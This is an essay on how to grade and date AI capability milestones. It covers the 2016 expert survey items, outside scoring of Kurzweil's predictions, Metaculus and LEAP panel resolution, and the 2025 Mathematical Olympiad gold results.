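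The 2016 wording sets the standard as a bilingual person unskilled at translation, and 2024 is a best estimate of when AI met it. This date is an inference, because WMT compares machines with translation agencies, not amateurs. If several systems can beat an agency, they can presumably beat someone with no training, but the poor quality of some agency translations makes this less certain. The 2024 results that *REBEAL* reports also cover only a few language pairs, so a cautious grader might wait for the broader 2025 results. A date before 2023 would be hard to justify. Microsoft's system beat non-professional translations in 2018, but only for Chinese news, half of which was originally written in English.

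A grader who counts what a leading lab could have built within a year might move the date to 2023, the year by which researchers surveyed in 2016 gave the milestone even odds. Researchers in the 2022 survey gave a later even-odds date, 2027, which now looks about three years too late.

By 2025, machines had also met the professional standard for most of the language pairs WMT tested, since at least one machine translation significantly beat the human reference in nine of 15. But WMT doesn't choose its languages by popularity. Its annotators rated translations into Icelandic and Estonian that year but none into Spanish, French or Portuguese. Machines probably translate into those three languages better than into Icelandic, because they have far more text to learn from, but that is a guess, and the milestone emphasises those languages.

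On this evidence, AI systems have not yet met the strictest bar. In 2025 the human translator beat every system the annotators rated for Japanese, which is a major language. Kocmi and colleagues found that even the best systems struggled with non-standard input and specialised terms. To claim to have met this bar, a developer would have to compare serious errors as well as average scores, counting the human's serious errors by the same rules as the system's.

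### Transcribing speech

The transcription milestone raises the same questions on a smaller scale. The 2016 item required AI to match a typical human at transcribing speech in different accents against background noise. Alexander at first planned to mark it as not achieved, because he thought AI had to match the best human transcriptionists and fell far short of them. Levermore replied that the wording specifies a typical human. He had marked it as achieved because OpenAI had compared its speech-recognition model, Whisper, with professional transcribers and found it close to them and sometimes better. He reasoned that a system that can nearly match professionals should match ordinary people.

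They had largely agreed about how good Whisper was, but Alexander had interpreted the question as setting a higher standard. His published tables, which contradict each other on this task, shorten the description to transcribing varied accents "as well as a human". They omit that the comparison is with a typical human and that the speech is in a noisy environment.

The noise is the more serious omission. Speech recognition usually does best on clear recordings, and researchers had claimed human-level results on those for years. In 2018, Hassan and colleagues listed Switchboard, a standard collection of recorded telephone conversations, among the tasks on which machines had reached or passed human performance. Success on one such collection doesn't show that a system can transcribe people with different accents talking in a crowded pub.

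Researchers usually score transcripts by word error rate:

word error rate = (words wrong + words missing + words added) / words actually spoken

One reader of Levermore's post found a talk in which Whisper correctly transcribed "Hyderabad", where YouTube's captions had "hyper bus and". By this formula, that one misheard name counts as three errors, one wrong word and two added ones. He also looked for a sample with varied accents and background noise, which was surprisingly hard to find. He thought Whisper did somewhat worse on that sample than a typical person would, and he would have marked the milestone as not achieved, though close.

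Some later evidence comes from WMT's 2025 contest, for which Kocmi and colleagues transcribed 30- to 50-second clips from YouTube videos with a newer version of Whisper, which sometimes invented text. Translations of the speech clips were worse than those of any other kind of material, probably because of mistakes in the transcripts. This shows that Whisper was still making mistakes that mattered, but not that an ordinary person would have made fewer. Most people have never transcribed anything for a living, and they drop words, tidy up grammar and mishear unfamiliar accents.

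For clear speech, 2022 is a sound date under the typical-human bar. For the milestone as written, the date should be provisional, because OpenAI had compared Whisper with professionals and nobody in the exchange had a test against ordinary people in noise. A simple experiment would supply that test by giving Whisper and a few dozen members of the public the same noisy recordings, letting the people replay the audio as often as they like, and comparing word error rates.

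## Literal wording, intended meaning and who decides

Alexander had misread the transcription milestone, and Levermore could correct him by pointing to the words "typical human". Other disputes in their 2023 exchange were harder to settle because the two sides took the same words to mean different things. In such cases, a grader can follow the literal wording or go by what the people who wrote the question probably meant.

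The argument for grading by the literal wording is that everyone can see it. Forecasters read it before they answer, so they know how they will be graded, and a grader who hopes for a particular result has less room to reach it. Alexander admires the immense effort that Metaculus users, who have points at stake, put into "rules-lawyering the resolution criteria". That effort is worthwhile only if Metaculus follows the criteria as written.

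The 2016 milestones are a sentence or two long, and AI Impacts wrote them before anyone knew what the systems would look like, so a phrase that nobody thought about much can decide the verdict. Grading by intended meaning avoids results that no forecaster would accept, such as denying a robot the laundry milestone because the shop employees it beat worked in a department store rather than a clothing store.

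It is hard to know what anyone intended. The person who drafted a question and the hundreds who answered it may have understood it differently, and a grader years later already knows what AI has done, which makes it easy to imagine that everybody meant exactly that. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey team had test respondents talk aloud about what they thought the questions meant. A grader could use notes from those sessions to learn how at least a few people understood a disputed phrase.

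Without such notes, a grader can still ask whether the forecasters would have given a different date if someone had cleared up the ambiguity in 2016. If they wouldn't have, it hardly matters which reading the grader picks.

### Python code and the word "given"

One milestone was to write Python code for simple algorithms like quicksort, a standard way to sort a list. Under the item's wording, the system is "given only" a definition of a sorted list and a few worked examples of quicksort putting lists in order.

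OpenAI's Codex could write such code in 2021, the year Alexander chose. But Codex had learned from huge amounts of public code, which included finished versions of quicksort. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts therefore thought the milestone had not been met, and said he felt strongly that language models don't count for the sorting milestones. Levermore replied that "given" refers to what the system receives when someone asks it for the code, after training is over. He argued that a limit on training would have been worded "trained only on". He pointed to the StarCraft milestone, in which the system is "given a video of the screen" while it plays but can surely learn from other material beforehand.

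The rest of the survey's list supports Levermore's reading of the literal wording, because other milestones explicitly restrict training. Another sorting milestone refers to the lists in the system's training set, and the Go milestone limits the number of games a program may train on.

Stein-Perlman has the better argument about the intended meaning. A system that has already been trained on many copies of quicksort doesn't need examples of lists being sorted. The examples make sense only if the system is supposed to infer the code from them. That is a much harder task, and a forecaster who understood it that way would have given a later date. The median respondent gave even odds of success by 2026, which might suggest that people had the harder task in mind, though they may just have underestimated how soon machines would write code of any kind.

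A small experiment could make the dispute unnecessary. Someone could invent a new sorting method, show a model several lists going through it, and ask for the code. The model couldn't have copied the answer, so a success would satisfy both men.

They also differed at first over the milestone about sorting lists much larger than any in training. Levermore relied on a paper whose algorithm sorted up to a billion numbers and was on average 3.38 times as fast as a standard C++ routine. Stein-Perlman doubted that this was the kind of system the question described, but he deferred to Levermore after reading a draft of his post, so their agreement reflects only Levermore's reading. Levermore pointed out that nobody had tried to find holes in his reasoning. The speed figures are good evidence that the algorithm is efficient, but they don't settle whether it learned to sort in the way the milestone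 required.

### StarCraft: which players, and how many clicks

The StarCraft milestone was to beat the best human players of StarCraft 2 at least half the time, given a video of the screen. Levermore first marked it as achieved because AlphaStar had beaten professional players more than half the time. Alexander objected that it had not beaten the absolute champions. Levermore thought "the best human players" could mean professionals in general or the very best individuals, and decided the second reading was more natural. AlphaStar had won two of three games against the champion Serral, but Serral was playing under heavy restrictions. Levermore changed his verdict to "not achieved" on 3 March 2023.

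Another reader thought either verdict was reasonable, for reasons unrelated to the word "best". DeepMind had limited how many actions AlphaStar could take per minute, since a program that wins by clicking faster than any human is boring to watch. The milestone has no such limit, and the reader saw no reason to doubt that AlphaStar could beat any player without it. He acknowledged that the milestone requires a program to play from the pixels on the screen, which AlphaStar did not do, but thought developers could fix this by adding software to interpret the picture.

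The literal wording was stricter than DeepMind's experiment about what the program saw, and more lenient about how fast it could act. A forecaster told in 2016 that the program would have to read the screen might have added a year or so to their estimate. One told that it could issue thousands of precise commands a minute would have had reason to predict a much earlier date. The lack of any stated speed limit is therefore the ambiguity that matters.

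Under the literal wording, an unrestricted program could meet the milestone by clicking faster than a champion whose strategy was better. Some forecasters would probably say this wasn't what they had predicted. But nobody in the exchange knew of a public match in which any version had beaten the champions on equal terms, so a grader who requires public achievement could mark the milestone as not achieved without deciding what the milestone meant.

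### Explaining a game

Levermore moved the other way, on thin evidence, on the milestone of explaining a machine's choice of moves in a game. He had marked it as not achieved, but changed his mind after Alexander told him about a news report on a Meta program that had beaten people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, and about a partial game of chess in which ChatGPT had explained all its moves. ChatGPT had then begun to hallucinate and make impossible moves, but Alexander thought it had the skill of explanation "down pat".

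Levermore thought ChatGPT explained chess moves well, which he hadn't expected. He played Scrabble with it and thought it explained those moves well too. He then asked it to imagine watching Agent57 play the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* for ten seconds, and it clearly summarized what the imagined Agent57 was doing and why. That left him "just about convinced enough" to change his verdict to "achieved".

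The wording covers "any computer game that can be played well by a machine". Levermore had tried one game, heard about part of another, and seen a description of play that never took place. The *Montezuma's Revenge* test shows that ChatGPT could write a convincing paragraph about a famous game, but it is the weakest of the three because there were no moves to explain.

What would be better evidence depends on what "explain" means here. If an explanation only has to satisfy the listener, a grader could show people a range of games and ask whether ChatGPT's accounts made sense to them. If it has to give the real reason for the move, a plausible account isn't enough. A chess program might sacrifice a knight because its search found a forced win 14 moves later, while ChatGPT explains that the sacrifice "opens up the centre". The grader would need access to the program's search to compare it with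 ChatGPT's account. Levermore's evidence gives some support to "achieved" under the first meaning and almost none under the second.

### Every Atari game

Literal grading produces its oddest result on the milestone of beating professional testers at all Atari games. Zhang and colleagues credited Agent57 with this milestone, but Levermore did not. Agent57 had played the standard set of 57 games, but there are hundreds of Atari games. If "all" is taken literally, one obscure game that no researcher has tested could keep the milestone open forever.

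Machine-learning researchers in 2016 knew the standard set well, and probably few of them were forecasting when somebody would get round to the remaining games, so Zhang and colleagues' reading of "all" is better. A grader who adopts it still has to check the human side of the comparison, since beating a benchmark score on each game isn't quite the same as beating a professional tester asked to play for a win. Alexander's table makes the milestone even harder by shortening it to beating "the best human Atari players", and marks it with a cross.

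The shorthand and the literal wording both lead to "not achieved", but for different reasons. Someone who saw only the two crosses might think Levermore and Alexander had confirmed each other's verdict.

### Five kilometres, or twenty-one

The 2016 list also included a two-legged robot beating the fastest human runners in a 5 km race through city streets. Respondents gave this a 50% chance of being feasible by 2026. No one appears to have held such a race, but Beijing has twice held a half-marathon for humanoid robots.

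The robots in the first race, in April 2025, could not match human runners. Macao News' *Shenzhen's Honor robot smashes the human world record at the Beijing half-marathon* reports that only six of 20 teams finished. China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026) adds that most of the robots could hardly move without remote control and that operators had to guide them all the way.

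A year later, on 19 April 2026, a robot from the Chinese smartphone maker Honor won the race in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026) attributes the time to the district authority that hosts the race. Another Honor robot finished in 48:19 under remote control, but the rules multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2. That raised its time to about 57:59 and put it behind three Honor robots that had steered themselves.

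| Part of the milestone | 2025 race | 2026 race |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot | Yes | Yes |
| Machine in control | No, operators guided the robots | Yes, though people helped the winner up after a crash |
| Faster than the fastest humans | No, 2:40:42 | Yes, 50:26 against a world record of 57:20 |
| 5 km race | No, 21 km | No, 21 km |
| Fastest humans in the race | No | No, and people ran in a separate lane |

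A literal grader would mark the milestone as not achieved in either year, because the distance was wrong and the world-record holder wasn't there. The fastest man in Beijing in 2026 finished in 1:07:47, more than ten minutes slower than the world record.

The 2026 race satisfies the milestone's intended meaning. At its average speed over the whole course, the robot would cover 5 km in just under 12 minutes, which no human has ever done. Running four times as far is harder for a robot because it has to keep its battery charged and its motors cool for longer. It's hard to imagine a forecaster from 2016 insisting on a shorter race after seeing that result.

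The crash is a better objection than the distance. According to Macao News, the winner ran into a railing near the end and people helped it back up. A human athlete who accepted that kind of help might be disqualified. Mint's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, posts time faster than human world record* (2026) reports that another robot hit a barrier and that only about 40% of the robots ran autonomously. But the milestone requires one robot to win one race, and the winner crashed long after passing the 5 km mark.

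Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong' in 100-meter final* (2026) reports that the two-legged robot Tiangong Ultra has since beaten Usain Bolt's 100-metre record of 9.58 seconds, running 8.86 at a robot games in Beijing in August 2026. This adds little to the case for the 5 km milestone, because a sprint on an indoor track doesn't test endurance or finding the way through streets, and the half-marathon had already tested both.

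### Criteria that go out of date

More detailed criteria might reduce the need for interpretation, but they have problems of their own, as Metaculus users' questions about general AI show.

One of the site's most popular questions is when the first "weakly general" AI system will arrive. As Alexander describes it, the system must pass the SAT (the American college entrance exam), interpret ambiguous sentences, play video games, pass a Turing test by convincing judges that it is human, and explain its choices to them. Each of these is much easier to check than "general intelligence".

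But somebody has to run the tests. Labs run a new test to show that they are making progress. Once their models can pass it easily, they lose interest and move to harder tests, and nobody has much reason to go back and put a single system through the whole set. One highly ranked forecaster, commenting on the question, was more concerned about whether any given AI would actually take all the tests than about whether one could pass them within the decade.

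This problem gets worse as a question adds conditions. Suppose a capable system exists and the question requires four tests, each with an independent 90% chance that someone will run it properly on that system before the deadline. The chance that all four are run properly in time is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Forecasters who were certain that the capability would exist should give the question only about 66%.

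The test that a question relies on can also disappear. The question's Turing test appears to take its standard from the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest that seems to have lapsed after 2019. If so, a literal grader can't wait for a winner, and someone has to decide whether a similar test with different judges would count. That requires judging what the question's writer intended, which the wording was designed to avoid. Similarly, AI Digest's question about OpenAI's persuasion rating had no answer after OpenAI dropped the category.

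Question writers can't foresee every change, but they can say who will choose a substitute if a test disappears and what it must resemble. They can also let a grader accept strong indirect evidence, such as a model's results on a harder exam. Both fixes give the grader more discretion, so it matters more who the grader is.

### Kurzweil's record, by Kurzweil and by others

The inventor Ray Kurzweil and several groups of outsiders have each graded the predictions for 2009 in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), which provides unusually good evidence of how much the choice of grader matters. Kurzweil told Fortune (2017) that 86% of the predictions had been correct and 78% "exactly to the year".

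Stuart Armstrong wasn't satisfied with the ratings he found online, so he organised his own. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he split the book's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each one as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false. He recruited on the forum LessWrong and on Reddit, according to a companion post on the method, also titled *Assessing Kurzweil*. Eighteen people offered to help and nine did. Each got the statements in a different random order, so that if they gave up halfway, the gaps wouldn't all fall in the same part of the book. A second group graded the predictions through Youtopia, a site where volunteers earned points for good works.

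| Grader | Predictions counted | Correct or mostly correct |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, earlier tally | 108 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, later tally | 147 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | Not given | 30% |

IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that Kurzweil rated 89 of the 108 predictions in the earlier tally as entirely correct and another 13 as essentially correct. The magazine called scoring him difficult and contentious.

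Even the number of predictions was debatable. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be conventional. Armstrong counted this as two predictions, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. Another person might count one prediction and mark it false. Readers of Armstrong's post argued at length about whether Kurzweil deserved credit for the local roads, since hardly anyone would have predicted otherwise.

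However, splitting can't explain most of the gap. Even if Armstrong's 25 extra statements were all false, Kurzweil's 127 successes would still be 74% of the 172 total, far above 42%.

Some of the rest probably comes from vague words. One reader noticed that Kurzweil seemed to call something "common" if people could buy it at all, whatever it cost and however few had it. Another thought it unfair to mark his forecast that solar power would reach a tipping point around 2010 as wrong, because solar became competitive in Spain in 2012. Kurzweil's critics may also have known less than he did about the latest technology. But a forecaster who can choose the generous meaning of each word after seeing what happened will nearly always end up with a good record.

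The outside graders weren't neutral either. They had chosen to grade a famous futurist's predictions in their free time, and they knew whose predictions they were. Their results also varied. The two groups of volunteers were 12 percentage points apart, and Armstrong, who graded ten predictions picked at random, found half of them at least partly true. These results are good evidence that 86% is much too high, but they don't show whether the right figure is nearer 30% or 50%.

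Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with 105 statements about 2019. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* asked for volunteers, and 34 of the 46 who signed up sent back grades. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* summarises the results as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false.

Armstrong told the graders to judge the world as it had been in 2019, because the pandemic changed it while they were working. One reader noted that two of Kurzweil's predictions, that most teaching and most meetings would be remote, were false in 2019 but became true in 2020. Read literally, these predictions came true a year late. But Kurzweil had predicted that better technology would draw people away from classrooms and offices, and they left because of the pandemic.

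This time, Armstrong also published how much the graders disagreed on each statement. He coded the ratings from 1 for true to 5 for false and calculated their standard deviation, which is 0 if everyone agrees and 2 if half say "true" and half say "false". The average was 0.97. The graders agreed unanimously on five statements, all rated false and most about virtual reality. They disagreed most, at 1.7, about the claim that computing is everywhere, so a student without a computer is "rarely an issue". Armstrong suspected that they interpreted "everywhere" and "rarely" differently. Readers can use figures like these to see which of Kurzweil's failed predictions are beyond dispute and which depend on the wording.

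### Judges who have compared notes

Alexander relied on three judges for the poker verdict and for the five milestones he credits to ChatGPT, which is better than relying on one person. But he doesn't name the judges or give their separate verdicts, so a reader can't tell how many of the ChatGPT rulings, if any, were split.

Alexander's exchange with Levermore gives a rough measure of how often two careful graders agree. When Alexander first wrote to him, they disagreed about five of the 32 milestones: translation, transcription, StarCraft, the school essay and explaining a game. This count leaves out the sorting milestones, where Alexander was passing on Stein-Perlman's doubts. Assuming he listed all their differences, they agreed on 27 of the 32, or 84%.

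Some of that agreement is easy to come by, because both men marked about two-thirds of the list as not achieved. Kappa, the measure that Toral and colleagues used for translation raters, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two graders who marked 10 and 11 milestones as achieved at random would agree about 56% of the time, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.65. That is respectable agreement, but the graders still disagreed on roughly one milestone in six.

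After they talked, Levermore changed his verdicts on StarCraft and explaining a game, and Alexander changed his on translation and transcription. In the first of Alexander's published tables, they still disagree only about the essay. Agreement is now 97% and kappa is 0.93.

The conversation almost certainly improved some of the verdicts. But the later figure of 97% doesn't show that the milestones are clear, because each man had heard the other's arguments before settling on his answer. Someone who saw the two lists separately might mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. The earlier figure of 84% is a better guide to how a third person would grade the milestones.

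### Asking what a panel will say

The Forecasting Research Institute deals with vague questions by naming the judges in advance. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) consists of more than 300 experts and 60 superforecasters, who answer a survey every month alongside 1,400 members of the public. The panel will later decide the outcome of some questions, an arrangement called panel resolution.

In the spring 2026 survey, for example, the institute asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The median expert answered 80%, with 2050 as the median year if it happens. Panelists were to count a commercial system as AGI if it outperforms the 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human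 labour.

No single test could cover all of that, and a test chosen now would be out of date long before 2050. A panel can look at whatever evidence exists at the time and recognise a result that plainly meets the spirit of a question, as the Beijing half-marathon does, without rewriting the criteria.

Panelists will still have to interpret the wording. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's write-up summarises AGI as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The best human in the world is a much higher bar than the 90th percentile in the full definition, so a panelist who remembered the footnote might still vote "not yet" years after a colleague who remembered the full definition had voted "yes".

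A panel can go out of date as well. The monthly surveys are due to run through 2028, but one question depends on what panelists will choose in December 2030, and the AGI question could stay open for the rest of the century. Someone will have to reconvene the panel and replace members who have left or died. The replacements might have taken up AI because they already thought it was close to human level.

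### A share is not a probability

Panel resolution also led the institute to misreport one of its own results. Early LEAP respondents read three descriptions of the world in 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks and finds new cures for cancer. Respondents predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each description as the closest match in December 2030. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%.

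The institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, originally presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Yarrow Bouchard, a reader, objected with an election analogy. If a forecaster expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning isn't 55%, and may be 80% or 90%.

The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out how far apart the numbers could be. Let P be an expert's probability that progress will be rapid, a the share of panelists who would say "rapid" if it was, and b the share who would say so if it wasn't. The expected share is then:

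expected share = P × a + (1 − P) × b

Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to say it happened if it does and 20% to say so if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%. That is also the best forecast, because the institute scores these forecasts by squared error, which rewards predicting the average. Under absolute error, the best forecast would be 20%, the share in the likelier case, even though the expert's view of AI would be the same.

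Working backwards from an answer to P is worse, because two people can give the same answer while disagreeing widely about how likely rapid progress is. Someone who answers 23% has a P of 26% if they trust the panel never to say "rapid" wrongly, but only 4% if they expect a fifth of the panel to say "rapid" regardless.

It's also doubtful that respondents did any of this arithmetic. The question was three and a half pages long, nearly all of it describing the scenarios, with no reminder at the end of what to predict. One respondent, the superforecaster David Mathers, later said he had misread it. There is no way to know how many others simply wrote down their probability of rapid progress, but if many did, the original headline may have been closer to what respondents believed than the corrected one.

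The institute corrected its report and its announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". It also defended the design, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, so a direct question would have no agreed answer to score. Ezra Karger of the institute added that a panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still usefully forecast what the others will say. He also pointed out that the error concerned one question in a long report and didn't greatly affect its main findings.

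These are good reasons to include a question about the panel, but not to leave out the direct one. titotal suggested asking for both the probability of each scenario and the probability that it would be the panel's most common choice. The first would show what experts think about AI, and the second would give the institute something to score. The spring 2026 question about AGI is already closer to this, since "more than half of the panel will agree" either happens or doesn't, so the 80% is a probability. But it is the probability of a vote, so an expert who expects the panel to be slow to admit that AGI exists should give a later date for the vote than for AGI itself.

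### What blinded graders would add

In all of these arrangements, the judges could see the forecasts. Levermore and Alexander both knew the experts' dates when they graded, and Armstrong's volunteers knew that they were grading Kurzweil. A judge who knows that the experts expected AI to write school essays in 2023 may find it easier to accept a borderline essay from that year.

For the 2016 list, blinding the graders would take little work. One person could collect the best evidence for and against each milestone, with its full original wording. Three or four others, who hadn't seen the forecasts or discussed the cases, would then give two verdicts on each, one based on the literal wording and one on their best guess at what the question meant. At half an hour per milestone, each grader would need about 16 hours. They could talk afterwards and change their minds, as Levermore and Alexander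 did, provided they published the first set of verdicts too.

Blinding has limits. Anyone who follows AI closely enough to judge AlphaStar may remember what the experts predicted, and whoever assembles the evidence can bias the result by leaving things out. An overall agreement rate based on 32 milestones is also imprecise. If two graders agree on 27, the true rate could plausibly be from 68% to 93%.

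The verdicts on individual milestones would be more useful than the overall rate. If every grader judged the 5 km race achieved under the intended meaning but not under the literal wording, readers would know that the dispute was about wording and that more evidence wouldn't help. If graders split on "explain" under both readings, someone should test more games. If they all independently gave the same verdict on poker, a forecaster who disputed it would find it hard to blame the judge.

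## Which event fixes the date

Graders who agree that AI has achieved a milestone can still date it more than a year apart, because several events could each count as the achievement. Which event to use depends on the question the grader is trying to answer.

| Event | Question its date answers |
|---|---|
| The developer finishes training the model | When did a system with this ability first exist? |
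| The model first succeeds in a test inside the company | When did anybody know? |
| The developer announces the result | When did everyone else hear of it? |
| A paper explains the method | When could other researchers study it and try to repeat it? |
| Outsiders confirm the result | When did people no longer have to take the developer's word? |
| The public can use the system | When could other people benefit from it, or misuse it? |

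The events don't always come in this order. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs, was still training during its best-known test, by practising on variations of the test problems. Outside experts marked its answers before the company announced the result, and the paper on its method came out more than 15 months later.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

AlphaProof's test was the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school pupils. Contestants attempt six problems, three in each of two sessions of four and a half hours. Each problem is worth 7 points, for a total of 42, and roughly the top 8% of contestants win gold. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025) reprints the median of a running forecast for the first AI gold medal. The median was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later and 2026 by July 2024.

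That same month, AlphaProof and a geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). Unlike pupils, the systems had help from people, who first translated the problems into a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others.

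In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported scoring 35 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad, exactly the gold threshold, with models that read the ordinary problem statements and wrote proofs in prose. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's announcement. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) is Google's announcement.

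| | Google DeepMind, 2024 | OpenAI, 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 28 of 42 | 35 of 42 | 35 of 42 |
| Gold threshold that year | 29 | 35 | 35 |
| Time | Minutes for one problem, up to three days for others | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Within the 4.5-hour limit |
| Form of the problems | Formal language, after human translation | Ordinary language | Ordinary language |
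| Markers | Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, both past IMO gold medallists | Three former IMO medallists, who had to agree | IMO coordinators, who also mark the pupils' scripts |
| Announcement | 25 July 2024 | 19 July 2025 | 21 July 2025 |

OpenAI had not entered the contest, as Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports, so the coordinators didn't mark its scripts. OpenAI announced its result two days before Google announced its certified one, but no official grade for OpenAI's work followed. Google's scripts already had their official marks when the company made its announcement. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said it had not announced on the Friday because the IMO Board wanted experts to verify the results and the pupils to get their applause first. Harmonic, a smaller company, said the Board had asked it to wait until 28 July. Its system had solved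 the same five problems, according to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025).

All three companies had worked on the same exam, and the order of these announcements reflects publicity and manners more than mathematics. Someone who credits the first announcement will name OpenAI and 19 July, while someone who requires official marks will name Google and 21 July.

### What the coordinators confirmed

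Official marking established that Google's proofs were correct, but not how the model had produced them. Luong and Lockhart acknowledge that the IMO's review did not cover the system, the process or the underlying model. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reports that Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, said the organisation could not validate how much computing power was used, whether people had stepped in, or whether the results could be reproduced. A grader who picks 21 July because it is the official date is therefore still trusting Google that the model kept to the time limit and had no help.

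Even slight help could change a score. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* would call it cheating if the prompt for the fourth problem contained the number 6 anywhere. Google disclosed that it had given its model a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general tips on Olympiad questions, roughly what a pupil gets from a coach.

The mathematician Terence Tao listed ways to make the contest easier for a human team. The leader could allow several days per problem, submit only the best of six pupils' answers, or quietly withdraw the team if nobody solved anything. He thought pupils who might not reliably win bronze under normal rules could reach gold with some of these changes. Quiet withdrawals matter most for dating a first success. If five labs enter, each with a 20% chance of gold, there is a 67% chance that at least one can announce a gold, though none could count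 on repeating it. In 2025, however, three companies' systems solved the same five problems, so luck is unlikely to explain the result.

The lack of official marks weakens OpenAI's claim less than it seems to. Chen (2025), in *IMO 2024 and 2025*, explains that the coordinators' marking scheme for each problem is technically supposed to stay internal. These schemes matter mainly for partial credit. OpenAI's model gave complete solutions to five problems and none to the sixth, so its markers had little partial credit to decide, and the company posted the proofs for anyone to check.

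### A threshold that moves every year

The date also depends on how hard the problems were. In three of the ten years before the 2025 contest, four complete solutions were enough for gold, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*. In a year like that, AlphaProof's 28 points would have earned gold, and a grader willing to overlook the three days and the translation would have dated the milestone to July 2024.

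The 2025 Olympiad problems were unusually uneven in difficulty. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team and was a coordinator that year, gave the five problems that the AI systems solved difficulty ratings between 5 and 25, and the one they failed a 50. AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 the year before. Chen wrote a full solution to the third problem within an hour, though he normally feels lucky to solve a problem from that slot in four and a half hours. Forty-five contestants tied on 35 points, and only 26 did better, according to Scientific American.

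Epoch AI concluded that the gold medals were weak evidence of new mathematical ability, because the solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve. It did see a gain in reliability, since each model submitted one answer per problem and wrote five proofs without a logical gap. On this view, July 2025 is the right date for the medal, but AI had most of the skill needed to win it earlier.

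### How the bets came out

People who had bet on the Olympiad had chosen different events, so the same results settled their bets differently. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* describes a 2022 bet between two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano, who wrote it, and Eliezer Yudkowsky. They bet on whether an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold in any year up to 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%. If it happened, Yudkowsky would gain one "bit" of credit, because log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1.

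According to a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a question on the prediction site Manifold, Christiano had said he would concede regardless of whether the AI worked in ordinary or formal language. The July results therefore met the main condition. But he had also given less than a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and neither OpenAI nor Google solved it.

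Manifold users reasonably gave opposite answers to two other questions. *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* settled as yes for mathematics. *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) settled as no on 29 July because it required a model that people outside the lab could use before the contest. A third question, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, required a report within a month of the contest, which gave labs time to publish while limiting the chance that solutions would leak into a model's training data. Under that rule, a lab that succeeded in July but didn't report it until September would not count.

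Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* lists another market, with about $1 million in trades, that depended on recognition by particular bodies. It named the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad, a prize, as its sources. The latest trades listed priced "No" at 99.9 cents on the dollar, so traders were almost certain that neither body would declare a winner in time. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* also relied on the Grand Challenge's committee.

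The Grand Challenge was built around Lean, the formal language that AlphaProof used. When the Lean community (2025) discussed the July results, one member objected to waiving agreed criteria after the event, and another said the challenge had never officially set formal rules. A forecaster who correctly predicted that AI would reach gold-medal standard in mathematics by 2025 could therefore still lose money.

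### When an old model turns out to be capable

People sometimes discover a model's capability months after its release. In one well-documented case, MathArena, a project that tests models on new contests, tried Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The model, which was public before the exam, earned 31.6% of the points, about 13 of 42, even though it wrote 32 solutions to each problem and chose the most promising one. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, then got correct solutions to five of the six problems from the same model without training it further.

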